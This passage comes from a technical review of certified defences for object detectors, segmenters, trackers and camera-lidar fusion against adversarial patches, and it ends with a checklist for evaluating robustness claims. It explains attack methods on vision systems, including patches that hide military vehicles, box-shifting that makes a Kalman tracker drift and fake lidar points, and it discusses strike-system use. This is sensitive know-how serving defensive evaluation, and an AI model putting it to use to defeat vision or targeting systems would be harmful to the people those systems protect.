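The last column matters most for military use. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against a patch at any location is the same as against a patch over the object, which is always the hardest case. In road safety, an attacker may be unable to put a patch on a pedestrian, but an army can put whatever it likes on its own vehicles to hide them, so the relevant certified recall is between 10% and 18%.

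### How little counts as detected

In these percentages, any overlap counts as a detection. This is why ObjectSeeker can certify 82.3% of KITTI objects against far patches, although the detector finds only 80% of them at an IoU of at least 0.5 with no attacker.

When the patch is over the object, the share of objects certified falls sharply as the detection must cover more of the object. On VOC, 18.0% of objects are certified when any overlap is enough, but the average over required coverage from 0 to 100% is 4.4%. For far patches, that average is 34.5%.

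The attacker can also exploit the loose criterion. Suppose an image contains ten trucks, all certified, and a patch makes the detector report one "truck" box that covers the whole image. Every truck box from the masked runs lies inside it, so step 4 deletes them all. Only the useless whole-image box remains, but all ten certificates hold because it covers every truck.

Xiang and colleagues point out that the loose criterion also fails to distinguish an alert from a recovery. A method that only raises alerts could instead output an image-sized box for every class and count as having detected everything.

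Another version of ObjectSeeker certifies an IoU of 0.5, but only against far patches. It treats boxes near the blanked-out region separately and deletes a box from elsewhere only if another box matches it with an IoU above 0.8. To get a certificate, the box from the patch-free run must overlap the true box with an IoU of at least some value between 0.63 and 0.70, depending on whether it is too small or too large.

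| Detector and benchmark | Any overlap | IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 58.9% | 48.3% |
| Swin, VOC | 68.0% | 34.9% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| Swin, COCO | 34.9% | 28.6% |

On VOC, Swin, a two-stage transformer-based detector, does better than the other detector under the loose criterion but worse under the strict one, so the overlap measure has to be fixed before choosing a detector by certified recall. Nobody appears to have certified an IoU of 0.5 for patches close to or over the object.

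### Patches and segmentation maps

Blanking out half the image doesn't work for segmentation, because every pixel needs a label, including the blanked ones. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) solves this with Demasked Smoothing, which hides parts of the image, uses an inpainting model to fill them in from their surroundings, and then runs any segmentation network on the result. The method can provide either certified recovery or certified detection.

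To raise alerts, the method hides one vertical strip of the image at a time and fills it in. The strips are wide enough and close enough together that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. A pixel passes if its label is the same in the unmasked image and in every filled-in version, and otherwise the method raises an alert for that pixel. Suppose a pixel passes on the clean image with the label "truck". After an attack, the filled-in version that hides the patch is the same as it was for the clean image, so it still gives "truck". If the attack changes the pixel's label in the unmasked image to "road", the two labels disagree and the method raises an alert.

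For recovery, the method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five versions, each showing only every fifth column. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five versions. If all five agree on a pixel's label on the clean image, at least three still give that label after any attack, so the majority vote does not change.

The results below are for BEiT-B, a transformer, on ADE20K, a benchmark of everyday scenes with 150 classes. Pixels count as certified only if the model also labels them correctly.

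| | Patch size | Mean IoU, no attack | Certified pixels | Certified recall, large classes | Certified recall, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 53% | – | – | – |
| Alert | 1% | 53% | 64% | 57% | 33% |
| Recovery | 0.5% | 25% | 46% | 41% | 13% |

Recovery halves the mean IoU because each version of the image shows only a fifth of it. Alerts leave the segmentation map unchanged, but about 20% of correctly labelled pixels trigger a false alert on a clean image. An operator would have trouble noticing an attack among so many false alerts.

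Because of how the method works, small objects do much worse than the averages suggest. Large classes, such as road and sky, fill more than 20% of the images they appear in, and their certified recall is far above the average over all classes. In alert mode, at least one strip completely hides any vehicle no wider than the assumed patch, so its pixels can pass only if the inpainting model paints the vehicle back in. Most small vehicles will therefore raise alerts when nobody is attacking. In recovery mode on a 512 by 512 image, each column is 36 pixels wide. A 20-pixel-wide vehicle inside one column is visible in only one of the five versions, and the other four will probably vote for whatever surrounds it. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge that small objects are fundamentally difficult because a patch can cover them completely.

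### When the proof stops applying

**Several patches.** ObjectSeeker's proof assumes a single patch. If one patch is to the left of a truck and another is to the right at the same height, every half-image that shows the whole truck also contains a patch. Blanking out two regions at a time can handle this, and Xiang and colleagues tried it on 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each. Certified recall was 52% for far patches, 25% for close ones and 5% for patches over the object. They checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates, not proofs. Yatsura and colleagues note that many scattered patches would make certification harder, and suggest this as a way to limit the use of their method in autonomous weapons.

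**A larger patch.** Demasked Smoothing sets the width of its strips from the assumed patch size, so a wider patch invalidates the proof. ObjectSeeker runs the same way for any patch size, but each reported certified recall holds only for the size tested. As the patch grows from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changes for far and close patches but falls steadily for patches over the object. A printed patch also takes up about four times as much of the image each time a drone halves its distance from the patch.

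In COCO, 47% of objects are smaller than 1% of the image, so a patch of that size can hide most of them completely. A vehicle painted all over is the extreme case because no part of it lies outside the patch, so none of these certificates covers the zebra-striped vehicles in Ukraine.

**False objects.** Neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker limits the false objects an attacker can add. ObjectSeeker probably makes adding them easier, because a false truck has to appear in only one of 121 runs to reach the output, although a stricter score threshold for the masked runs helps. With DetectorGuard, an attacker might trigger alerts, each of which discards every box in the frame. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking each reported box with a robust classifier and dropping those it labels as background, but they present this as an empirical defence without a proof.

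The proofs allow any pixel values inside the patch, but an attacker with a printed patch is limited by printing, lighting and viewing angle. Robustness against printed patches is therefore probably higher than the certified figures.

### Runs per frame

DetectorGuard runs each of its two networks once per image. On a single graphics card, this roughly doubles the detector's running time on VOC, from 54 to 103 milliseconds.

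ObjectSeeker needs 121 runs of the detector per frame, or 3,630 a second for video at 30 frames a second. At 5 milliseconds per run, one frame takes 0.6 seconds. The runs are independent, so they can be spread over several processors. With 10 lines in each direction instead of 30, the number of runs falls to 41. At that setting, eight graphics cards processed each 640-pixel image in 40 milliseconds, fast enough for 25 frames a second. Shrinking the images from 1,280 to 640 pixels lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%, but shrinking them to 320 lowered it to 41.2%. When computing power allows fewer than about 20 runs per frame, DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker.

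Certifying an object on a labelled test image takes no extra runs, because the masked images are the same for every patch position and the results of the 120 masked runs can be reused.

Demasked Smoothing needs five rounds of inpainting and segmentation for recovery, and more for alerts. On the 2,000 ADE20K validation images, recovery took about 11 seconds of GPU time per image and alerts took about 18.

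### Work since 2024

ObjectSeeker still appears to be the strongest certified patch defence for detectors, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) presents it as a large improvement on earlier work. Recent progress has mostly been on classifiers.

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) comes closest to detection. It certifies models that list every class present in an image, treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question and protecting each answer with an existing certified classifier. This limits false classes as well as missed ones, whereas the detector methods limit only missed objects. On COCO, the undefended model had an AP of 91.1% and the defended one 85.3%, with a certified AP of 44.9%. However, the output has no boxes and doesn't count objects, so a patch could hide nine of ten trucks without violating the certificate.

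An alert certificate for a clean image guarantees that every harmful patched version of it will raise a warning. If the clean image has no certificate, a patched version may raise no warning, and the operator of a deployed system, who sees only the patched version, can't tell whether the clean image was certified. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier methods fail to certify about one in four ImageNet images. Its method, HiCert, also raises a warning when the classifier's confidence on a masked version is low. For patches covering 2% of the image, this narrowed the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy from 9.1 points to 0.1. HiCert's guarantee also covers images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

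Recovery certificates have a similar problem. The leading methods for classifiers certify an image if its label stays the same wherever one or two masks are placed on it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a clean image has a certificate, these methods can never certify a version of it on which a patch has changed the classifier's label. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which differs from the patched image's label, so the patched image fails the test.

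MRCert avoids this by using up to four masks at once and applying different tests to clean and patched images. It reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet images carrying 16-pixel patches, where the best earlier method certified none. ObjectSeeker's certification step needs the true boxes and an assumed patch size, so it can measure certified recall on a test set but can't certify the detections in a live frame.

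## Carrying a guarantee from single frames to tracks and fused sensors

The certificates so far each cover one image. A tracker's output also depends on what it estimated in earlier frames, so an error in one frame can affect all later frames. As of early December 2026, no published certificate appears to cover a learned tracker from the video's pixels to the finished track. Existing guarantees cover parts of that process.

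### Two kinds of tracker

In the detect-then-track design, the tracker stores a position and a velocity for each object. It processes each new frame as follows:

1. A Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, predicts where each object should be now.
2. The tracker pairs the predictions with the detector's new boxes, often by IoU, and rejects pairs that are too far apart. This rejection rule is the gate.
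3. For each pair, the filter moves the prediction part of the way towards the detected box. The gain sets how far.
4. A track without a box keeps its prediction, and a box without a track starts a tentative new one.

Suppose a truck was at pixel 100, moving 4 pixels per frame, and the detector places it at 110 in the next frame. The predicted position is 104, so the gap is 6 pixels. With gains of 0.5 for position and 0.1 for velocity, the new estimates are 107 for position and 4.6 pixels per frame for velocity.

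Trackers use two counters to decide when tracks begin and end. For video at 30 frames a second, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended settings of 6 frames of steady detection to create a track and 60 frames without a match to delete one.

Learned trackers follow a single object that someone has marked. They keep an image of the object from the first frame, called the template, and look for the object in part of each new frame, called the search region. *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) describes three families. Siamese trackers process the template and the search region with the same network and look for the best match. Discriminative trackers also use the background to distinguish the target, and transformer trackers combine the template and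 search region inside the network.

### How a small shift becomes a lost target

Hiding an object from the detector is a poor way to attack a Kalman tracker, because the attack has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames. An attack with an independent 98% chance of success in each frame succeeds in all 60 only 30% of the time.

Jia, Lu and colleagues instead make the detector place the box slightly to one side. The box is still close enough to match the track, so the filter estimates a sideways velocity. The track then drifts away, and the real vehicle no longer matches it once normal detection resumes. In 20 driving clips, attacking three consecutive frames succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time.

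With the gains above, a single shift of 30 pixels moves the track by 15 pixels and adds 3 pixels per frame to its velocity. If the attacker then hides the vehicle for 60 frames, the track ends up 195 pixels away.

A detection certificate can limit this drift, but an IoU threshold of 0.5 is loose, since it allows a 60-pixel-wide box to shift sideways by 20 pixels. A limit on the box's position is more useful. Suppose a certificate in every frame keeps the detected centre within 10 pixels of the true one, the gains are fixed and the vehicle moves at constant speed. The track's position can then be wrong by at most about 12 pixels and its velocity by about 3 pixels per frame. If the attacker then hides the vehicle during a run of uncertified frames, the position error can reach 27 pixels after five frames and almost 190 after 60. The length of the gaps between certified frames therefore matters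 more than the average number of certified frames.

### Measured attacks on learned trackers

Learned trackers are also vulnerable to errors that build up from frame to frame. In *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2020) changed each pixel value by up to 10 grey levels and started each frame's perturbation from the previous one. This lowered accuracy more than attacking each frame from scratch.

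Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *LRR*, tested a defence for SiamRPN++, a widely studied Siamese tracker, on the VOT2019 benchmark. The defence rebuilds each frame from its neighbours, guided by a text label for the target. An attack cut the tracker's expected average overlap, a score where higher is better, to 0.079. The defence raised the score under attack to 0.283, above the undefended tracker's score on clean video. This is good evidence that the defence works against the attacks they ran, but it does not guarantee robustness to others.

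Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran four attacks on seven trackers and found that transformer trackers with deeper mixing of template and search region were more robust. Part of this advantage may come from a lack of suitable attacks, because several existing methods manipulate a tracker's list of candidate boxes and their labels, which the newest transformers no longer produce. Raising the perturbation limit also made little difference in some tests, which suggests the attacks made poor use of the higher limit.

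### A certified change to the Kalman filter

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Certifiable Security Patch for Object Tracking in Self-Driving Systems*, propose a software fix (the "patch" of the title) for the sideways-shift attack. They argue that the Kalman filter gives a detection more weight the further it is from the prediction. Their equations don't quite show this, because that weight, the Kalman gain, depends only on the noise settings and earlier frames. But the correction is proportional to the gap between detection and prediction and has no upper limit, so a larger shift does more damage.

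Their fix caps the gap between predictions and detections. The tracker records recent gaps separately for each direction, estimates the value that 95% of normal gaps stay below, and reduces any larger gap to that value. With a cap of 6 pixels, the 30-pixel shift in the earlier example would move the track by only 3 pixels and add 0.6 pixels of error per frame, so the error after 60 hidden frames would be 39 pixels instead of 195.

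The proof covers an attacker who shifts one object's box in a fixed share of frames and hides it in another fixed share, in any order. It states that the cap reduces the growth of the error by the ratio of the cap to the shift, which is 6/30 in this example. The result is much weaker than a robustness certificate:

- It starts from changes to boxes, not pixels, so it doesn't show which image changes could cause them.
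- It gives a growth rate up to an unstated constant, so no limit in metres follows from it.
- The argument treats normal gaps above the cap as if they never occurred, although by design about one in twenty exceeds it.
- It does not cover false boxes, attacks on several objects or swapped identities.

The measured results are more convincing. Pan and colleagues attacked four trackers on KITTI driving sequences and recorded the largest error in the target's position.

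| Tracker | Original filter | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (3D) | 1.71 m | 0.58 m |
| Apollo (3D) | 4.53 m | 0.30 m |
| Jia, Lu and colleagues' target (2D) | 413 pixels | 196 pixels |
| Apollo (2D) | 126 pixels | 91 pixels |

An error of about 0.9 metres is enough to make a car on a local road appear to have left the road. Both 3D trackers stay below that, but not at every setting. With the cap at the 99% level, AB3DMOT's largest error was 1.27 metres. The cap also did little to restore lost tracks, and AB3DMOT lost its target for up to 367 frames with or without it.

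### An illustration: three detections in five frames

This invented example shows which per-frame certificates together guarantee something about a track. The tracker confirms a track once it has matched detections in three of five consecutive frames. A parked vehicle is at pixel 200, and only horizontal positions matter. The attacker can move or hide the vehicle's box in any frame that has no certificate, but can't add other boxes.

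The gate comes from a common rule, which *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) also uses. The tracker accepts a detection if

$$z^\top Q^{-1} z \le \tau$$

where $z$ is the gap between prediction and detection, $Q$ describes how large such gaps normally are, and $\tau$ is set so that 99% of genuine detections pass. For two coordinates, $\tau$ is 9.21. If gaps have a standard deviation of 5 pixels in each direction, the gate is a circle with a radius of about 15 pixels.

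Suppose certificates for frames 1, 3 and 4 guarantee that the vehicle is detected with the right label and that no side of its box moves by more than 3 pixels. The centre is then between 197 and 203 in those frames. If the attacker hides the vehicle in frame 2, the detection in frame 3 is at most 6 pixels from the prediction, so it matches easily.

The attacker does better by moving the box in frame 2 to the edge of the gate. If the track started at 203, the false box can be at 218. With gains of 0.5 and 0.1, the track moves to 210.5 with a velocity of 1.5, and the prediction for frame 3 is 212. The certified box in frame 3 can be as low as 197, which is 15 pixels from the prediction, so it only just matches. In frame 4 the gap is at most about 11 pixels. The track therefore gets its three detections whatever the attacker does.

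If the certified intervals are 4 pixels instead of 3, the gap in frame 3 can reach 17 pixels, in which case the real box starts a new track. If the attacker also hides the vehicle in frame 5, the old track has detections only in frames 1 and 2 and the new one only in frames 3 and 4, so neither is confirmed.

| Certified frames | Certified position | What the certificates guarantee |
|---|---|---|
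| 1, 3, 4 | Within 3 pixels | A confirmed track on the vehicle |
| 1, 3, 4 | Within 4 pixels | Nothing about confirmation |
| 1, 4, 5 | Exact | Nothing, because the track can leave the vehicle |
| Any two | Exact | Nothing about confirmation |

The third row fails because two consecutive uncertified frames let the attacker pull the prediction 19.5 pixels away, beyond the gate. The track still gets its three detections, but two are false. For a strike system, a confirmed track in the wrong place may be worse than having no track.

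A tracker that matches by IoU has the same problem. One box could cover the left half of a truck and the next could cover the right half. Both have an IoU of 0.5 with the truck, so both satisfy a certificate at that threshold, yet they don't overlap.

The ban on extra boxes is also a strong assumption. A false box closer to the prediction could be matched instead of the real one, and most detection certificates don't rule that out. Gating doesn't stop false objects that move plausibly. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion*, sequences of 65 fake lidar (laser scanner) points created false detections that passed the 99% gate.

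### Why certified recall does not multiply

Test reports usually give certified recall for single images. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a small or partly hidden vehicle that has no certificate in one frame will probably have none in the next. Frames therefore can't be treated as independent draws when calculating the chance of at least three certified detections in five.

The table shows the share of vehicles with at least three certified frames out of five, for three values of certified recall.

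| Certified recall per frame | If frames were independent | If the same vehicles are certified in every frame | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3% | 15% | 0% | 25% |
| 60% | 68% | 60% | 33% | 100% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 83% | 100% |

At a certified rate of 90%, assuming independence reduces the share of unprotected vehicles from 10% to 1% with no evidence for the reduction, while at 15% the same assumption understates the result. The only reliable way to get the number is to count each vehicle's certified frames in labelled video.

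Failure probabilities from sampling are simpler to combine, because they add up across frames as they do across the bounds for one image, whether or not the frames are independent.

### A budget per frame or for the whole video

An l2 budget can limit the change to each frame or to the whole clip. With a limit of 0.36 per frame, an attacker can change a 30-frame clip by a total of 0.36 × √30 = 1.97. If 0.36 is the limit for the whole clip, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can change each frame by only 0.066.

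Suppose a vehicle's certified radii against disappearance in five frames are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the tracker again needs three detections. To leave it with fewer, an attacker must hide the vehicle in at least three frames. A budget of 0.25 per frame may be enough, but a budget of 0.25 for the whole video is not, because hiding the vehicle in the three frames with the smallest radii requires at least √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.30.

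The limit for the whole video gives better numbers, but it is hard to justify when an attacker controls the video feed and can alter every frame, or uses a printed patch, which appears in every frame. For l-infinity limits the two versions are the same, because the largest change in a clip is the largest change in any of its frames. The 10-level limit in the attack by Jia, Ma and colleagues is an l-infinity limit.

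### What a certificate for a learned tracker would need

The nearest published result is *TrajRS* (2026), which applies randomized smoothing to a related task, predicting where pedestrians will walk. The smoothed model outputs whether the prediction stays within a chosen distance of the true path in at least half of the noisy copies. There are two versions, one for the best of several predicted paths and one for all of them. These models take a tracker's output as their input, so the certificate covers only the step after tracking.

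Median smoothing could in principle treat a learned tracker and a whole clip as one function. Such a tracker returns one box per frame, so there would be no need to pair boxes across noisy copies. But with 2,000 copies, a five-second clip at 30 frames per second takes 300,000 runs, or 25 minutes at 5 milliseconds each. An ℓ2 perturbation budget of 0.36 for the clip is also only about 0.03 per frame if spread evenly.

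Certifying one frame at a time is difficult because the tracker cuts out its search region around its previous estimate, so an attack on one frame changes the next frame's input, as in the two-stage runway system. One possible solution is a proof by induction. Suppose the estimate may be up to 2 pixels off in each direction, so that there are 25 possible search regions at whole-pixel positions. If the next estimate is provably within 2 pixels of the truth for all 25, the same limit carries over to the following frame. The guarantee ends at the first frame without such a proof, and if the tracker updates its template, errors can also persist through the template.

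### From a box to a position

Some systems need the target's pose (its position and orientation in space), not only a box in the image. A common method finds known points on the object, such as a wing tip, and calculates the pose from where they appear. Checking each point separately is too strict, because the pose depends on all of them together. For example, if two errors may total at most 4 pixels, separate checks might allow 2 pixels per point and reject acceptable errors of 3 and 1.

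Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, check the points jointly. Their network finds 23 points on a parked aircraft in a 64 by 64 pixel image. They compute a set that contains every output the network could produce, and a solver then searches this set for an unacceptable combination of errors. If there is none, the image is certified. If the solver finds one, the result is unknown, because the set also includes outputs the network can't produce.

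The table shows the share of images certified against alterations that add one object, such as a person or vehicle, beside the aircraft. At the full tolerance, the pose may be wrong by up to 10 degrees in each angle and by up to 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three position axes.

| Tolerance | Joint check | Separate checks | Passed 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
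| Half | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| One fifth | 71.6% | 0% | 100% |
| One tenth | 10.3% | 0% | 88.7% |

Certification is harder when the objects cover part of the aircraft. With four altered images of this kind, the joint check certified 52% at full tolerance and averaged nearly four minutes per image.

The perturbation set contains only mixtures of the clean image and up to four altered ones. If one altered image has a truck on the left and another has it on the right, the mixtures include images with two faint trucks but none with a solid truck in the middle. A certificate therefore doesn't show that the network tolerates a truck at every position near the aircraft. The tolerances on the points also come from a linear approximation of the pose calculation, so the guarantee is weaker for the pose than for the points.

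In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) estimate a camera's pose without a learned detector. They use an event camera, which records changes in brightness, and a target of known shape, such as runway markings. Before the flight, they divide all possible camera poses into thousands of cells and compute, for each cell, which pixels the target could light up. When an image arrives, they discard the cells that don't fit it and narrow down the rest. The remaining set of poses is guaranteed to contain the true one.

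The remaining region contained the true pose in all 100 simulated landings and all 138 real images of a road sign. For the runway number "30", the region averaged 0.16% of the search space and took 2.8 seconds to compute. Because the space has six dimensions, a region that shrinks equally in each of them to reach 0.16% still spans about a third of every range, or roughly 100 metres of a 300-metre range of distances. The estimates were tighter close to the runway.

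The guarantee assumes that the target is visible, that its shape is known, and that noise never removes its edges from the image. An opponent can break the last assumption by covering one corner of the sign. The noise limit for the real images, 1% of pixels, was measured in one setup and may not hold in others. The method suits a cooperative landmark much better than an enemy vehicle.

### Cameras and lidar together

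Adding a second sensor doesn't always force an attacker to fool both. Pan and colleagues examined Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, which combines a camera with lidar. If a track matches a camera box but no lidar box, Apollo still counts the object as missing. By changing only the lidar detections, they made a simulated car brake for a vehicle driving straight ahead beside it. A certificate for the camera detector would therefore not guarantee an Apollo track.

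Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, provide what they describe as the first certificate for a system that fuses the two sensors. It covers real movements of the vehicle in front, which may rotate or be at a different distance, and not arbitrary changes to pixels or lidar points. The method works in three steps:

1. Choose a grid of angles or distances across the permitted range, and render the camera image and lidar points for each.
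2. Apply median smoothing at every grid point, with separate noise levels for the image and the lidar points.
3. Widen the percentiles to cover the movements between grid points, and take the worst bound over the whole grid.

If the image and the points at any permitted movement differ from those at the nearest grid point by at most $M_x$ and $M_p$, and the noise levels are $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$, the two ratios combine into a single number $r$:

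$$r^2 = (M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2$$

The median after the movement is then between the percentiles $\Phi(-r)$ and $\Phi(r)$ at the nearest grid point. For example, if the two ratios are 0.4 and 0.3, $r$ is 0.5, and the bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles. A finer grid reduces both ratios, but each grid point needs its own set of noisy copies. With 1,000 grid points and 1,000 copies each, one scene takes a million runs.

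In the CARLA driving simulator, Huang and colleagues reached 100% certified detection and 53% certified IoU under rotation. They report these as gains of 25 and 53 points over single-sensor models. These are the results they highlight, and they depend on the model and the movement.

The certificate assumes that the image and lidar data change no more between two neighbouring grid points than they do at the ends of that interval. Huang and colleagues check this assumption by experiment but don't prove it for every scene. They also certify only one vehicle, the one in front, and need a simulator that can render it at every angle. The certificate doesn't cover fake lidar points, stickers or camouflage.

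## Checking a reported certificate and wording the claim it supports

An evaluator may receive a certificate as a single figure, such as "certified recall of 60% at radius 0.5", without the details needed to tell whether the result is strong or worthless. The eight checks below start with the problems that can void the whole certificate.

### Is the certified model the one in the field?

A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed model, so the deployed system also has to run the model on noisy copies of each frame. The reported speed usually shows whether it does. If a supplier quotes a certificate from 2,000 copies and a rate of 30 frames a second on one processor, the two figures almost certainly describe different models.

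A subtler mismatch arises when the fielded system uses fewer noisy copies than the certificate assumes. With 100 copies, the median box edge that the system reports can lie anywhere between the true 35th and 65th percentiles. At a noise level of 0.25 and an l2 budget of 0.36, a truck must then appear in 96.6% of noisy copies instead of 92.5% for the certificate to hold, before allowing for sampling error in the certificate itself.

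A bound-propagation or Lipschitz certificate covers one set of weights and, strictly, one way of doing the arithmetic. Engineers often convert a network to 8-bit numbers before installing it on a drone, which changes both. Rounding can also cause verification tools to give wrong verdicts. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a benchmark designed around rounding errors on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. The evaluator should ask for a checksum of the certified weights file and compare it with the checksum of the deployed file.

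### Which failure and which changes does it cover?

The supplier should state the norm, the pixel scale and the image size beside every radius. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of up to 127 grey levels in every pixel value if it is an l-infinity limit, but only about a ninth of a grey level if it is an l2 limit spread evenly over a 640 by 640 colour image. The supplier should also say which failure the certificate rules out and how much overlap counts as a detection.

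Certificates for weather need extra care because the perturbation set has to resemble real weather. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a per-pixel limit large enough to include a night-time version of an image also includes images that no camera could form. They instead verified small steering networks in a driving simulator by rendering a clear and a degraded image at each road position and checking every blend between the two.

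Researchers first tried a standard formula for fog, which produced images that matched a simulator's fog reasonably well. They dropped it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A supplier who certifies a detector against "fog" or "haze" should therefore show that it responds to the modelled version roughly as it does to real fog or haze.

### Do abstentions and alerts count as errors?

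A weak score can look excellent if the supplier leaves abstentions out of the total. In the point-cloud tests by Fischer and colleagues, the certified model labelled 62% of points correctly and abstained on 32%. Dividing by the labelled points alone would give 91%, slightly better than the undefended network's 90%. A certified score at or above the undefended model's ordinary score is a strong hint that someone has left out the abstentions.

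Massena and colleagues count every blank pixel as wrong, reasoning that a blank still hampers any system that uses the output. This is the right default for a vehicle detector.

Defences that raise alerts need a reported false alert rate on clean images as well as certified recall, because their certified recall counts an alert as a success. With the YOLOR detector, DetectorGuard raised a false alert on 5.2% of clean Pascal VOC images, according to Xiang and colleagues. A supplier who reports only certified recall leaves out these false alerts, which are the main thing operators will notice.

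### How many images, and who chose the settings?

A certified share of 50% measured on 100 independent images has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The margin falls to about 3 points with 1,000 images and 1.4 with 5,000. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so 300 frames of one convoy may provide little more information than a single image.

Choosing settings on the test images inflates the score. Suppose a supplier tries six equally good noise levels, and chance moves each measured score by about 5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring level would look about 6 points better than it is. The bias is smaller, but not zero, when all six are tested on the same images.

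Good papers also sometimes choose settings on the same images they use for the final score. Massena and colleagues tried six noise levels for SegCertify in each comparison and reported the best, apparently on the same 100 images. This favours SegCertify, the competing method, so it doesn't weaken their case, but anyone who chooses a smoothed segmenter based on those figures should expect slightly worse results. Chiang and colleagues picked the best of eight ways to group and sort boxes on the 5,000 images that also gave their final score, though the large sample keeps the bias small. Xiang and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing ObjectSeeker's settings on separate validation images, and they found that other random validation sets led to the same choice.

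A worse practice is to pick the noise level separately for each image and keep the largest radius. Trying six noise levels on an image gives six chances of a wrong certificate. The proof also assumes the same model is run on the clean and attacked images, but choosing the noise level per image might give the attacked image a different level, and therefore a different model.

### How do failure probabilities add up over a test campaign?

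With a failure probability of 0.001 per image, a test of 10,000 images may contain 10 wrong certificates on average, and the chance of at least one could be close to 100%. If the software draws fresh noise for every image, the chance of more than 18 wrong certificates is below 1%.

Ten wrong certificates barely matter to a score of 60%. They matter more when few images are certified, because the limit on wrong certificates depends on how many images the evaluator tests, not on how many are certified. If only 500 of the 10,000 images receive a certificate, 10 wrong ones would be 2% of them.

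A formal test has little reason to use a loose limit, because tightening it takes few extra noisy copies. Keeping the chance of any wrong certificate in the campaign below 1% requires a failure probability of one in a million per image. For SegCertify on full-size Cityscapes images with a threshold of 0.75, this raises the minimum number of noisy copies from 75 to 99.

A confidence level also needs a unit, such as per bound or per image, and one reported without a unit should be questioned. Chiang and colleagues' 99.999% holds for each bound. With 7,200 bounds per image, the proven limit allows as many as 360 of 5,000 images to have at least one wrong bound.

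The evaluator should also check how the software generates its noise. If it restarts from the same random seed for every image, errors on different images can occur together, and the limit of 18 no longer holds. An attacker who knows the seed could also design an image that misleads the model under that particular noise. The guarantee does not cover this attack because it assumes that nobody knows the noise in advance.

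### Does the score survive retraining?

Le and Cao trained ten small classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. All ten classified handwritten digits with about 99.4% accuracy. At one perturbation size, a leading verifier certified an average of 54% of 100 test images per network, but the standard deviation was 29 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

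| Perturbation size (l-infinity) | Average certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The table shows part of the explanation. The average certified share falls by almost 60 points between sizes 0.006 and 0.008, so networks with slightly different limits get opposite results on the test. Reporting the certified share at several sizes, instead of at a single point on a steep curve, makes it much harder to exaggerate robustness.

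On a second task, spotting frost in images of Mars, the spread was 5 to 12 points. That is still comparable to the gains of 2 to 10 points that Le and Cao found in 11 papers on better certified training, none of which reported confidence intervals. They also split the 100 images in half and checked whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other. Scores on the two halves agreed almost perfectly for digits, but for frost the correlation fell as low as 31%. I would not put much weight on the 31% figure.

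 With only 50 images in each half, chance alone moves a score by about 7 points, which is more than the networks differed.

A different seed can't invalidate a certificate for a particular trained network. The spread matters when a supplier retrains the detector, for example to add a new type of vehicle, because the old certified score is then a poor guide to the new network's score. It also matters when suppliers compete, because a 5-point lead based on one training run each is weak evidence. These experiments used small classifiers, and detectors could behave differently, so the evaluator should ask for scores from several training runs.

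### Did anyone attack the certified model?

For the same model, attack budget and scoring rule, the certified score can't exceed the score under attack, and the score under attack shouldn't exceed the score with no attacker. If an attack within the budget pushes the score below the certified one, the proof or the software is wrong. Checking individual objects is a stricter test, because each successful attack on a certified object disproves that certificate. Certificates based on sampling allow a few such errors.

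The attack also shows how much of a low certified score comes from a loose proof. A single attack may miss the worst case. Massena and colleagues ran three attacks on each image and kept the most damaging one, which is good practice.

A weak attack makes this comparison useless. One simple test is to remove the budget limit, which should let any competent attack drive the score close to zero. If the score stays high, the attack is broken and its results are not evidence about the detector.

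### What lies outside the proof?

A certificate starts at the detector's input and ends at its output. Several parts of a fielded system lie outside that range or change its assumptions:

- **Optics.** Glare, a dirty lens or poor focus can change an image far more than a typical certified budget allows.
- **Compression.** An error of 4 grey levels per value on a 416 by 416 colour image has an l2 size of about 11, or 31 times a budget of 0.36. A certificate computed on original files therefore doesn't cover the compressed video that the detector receives.
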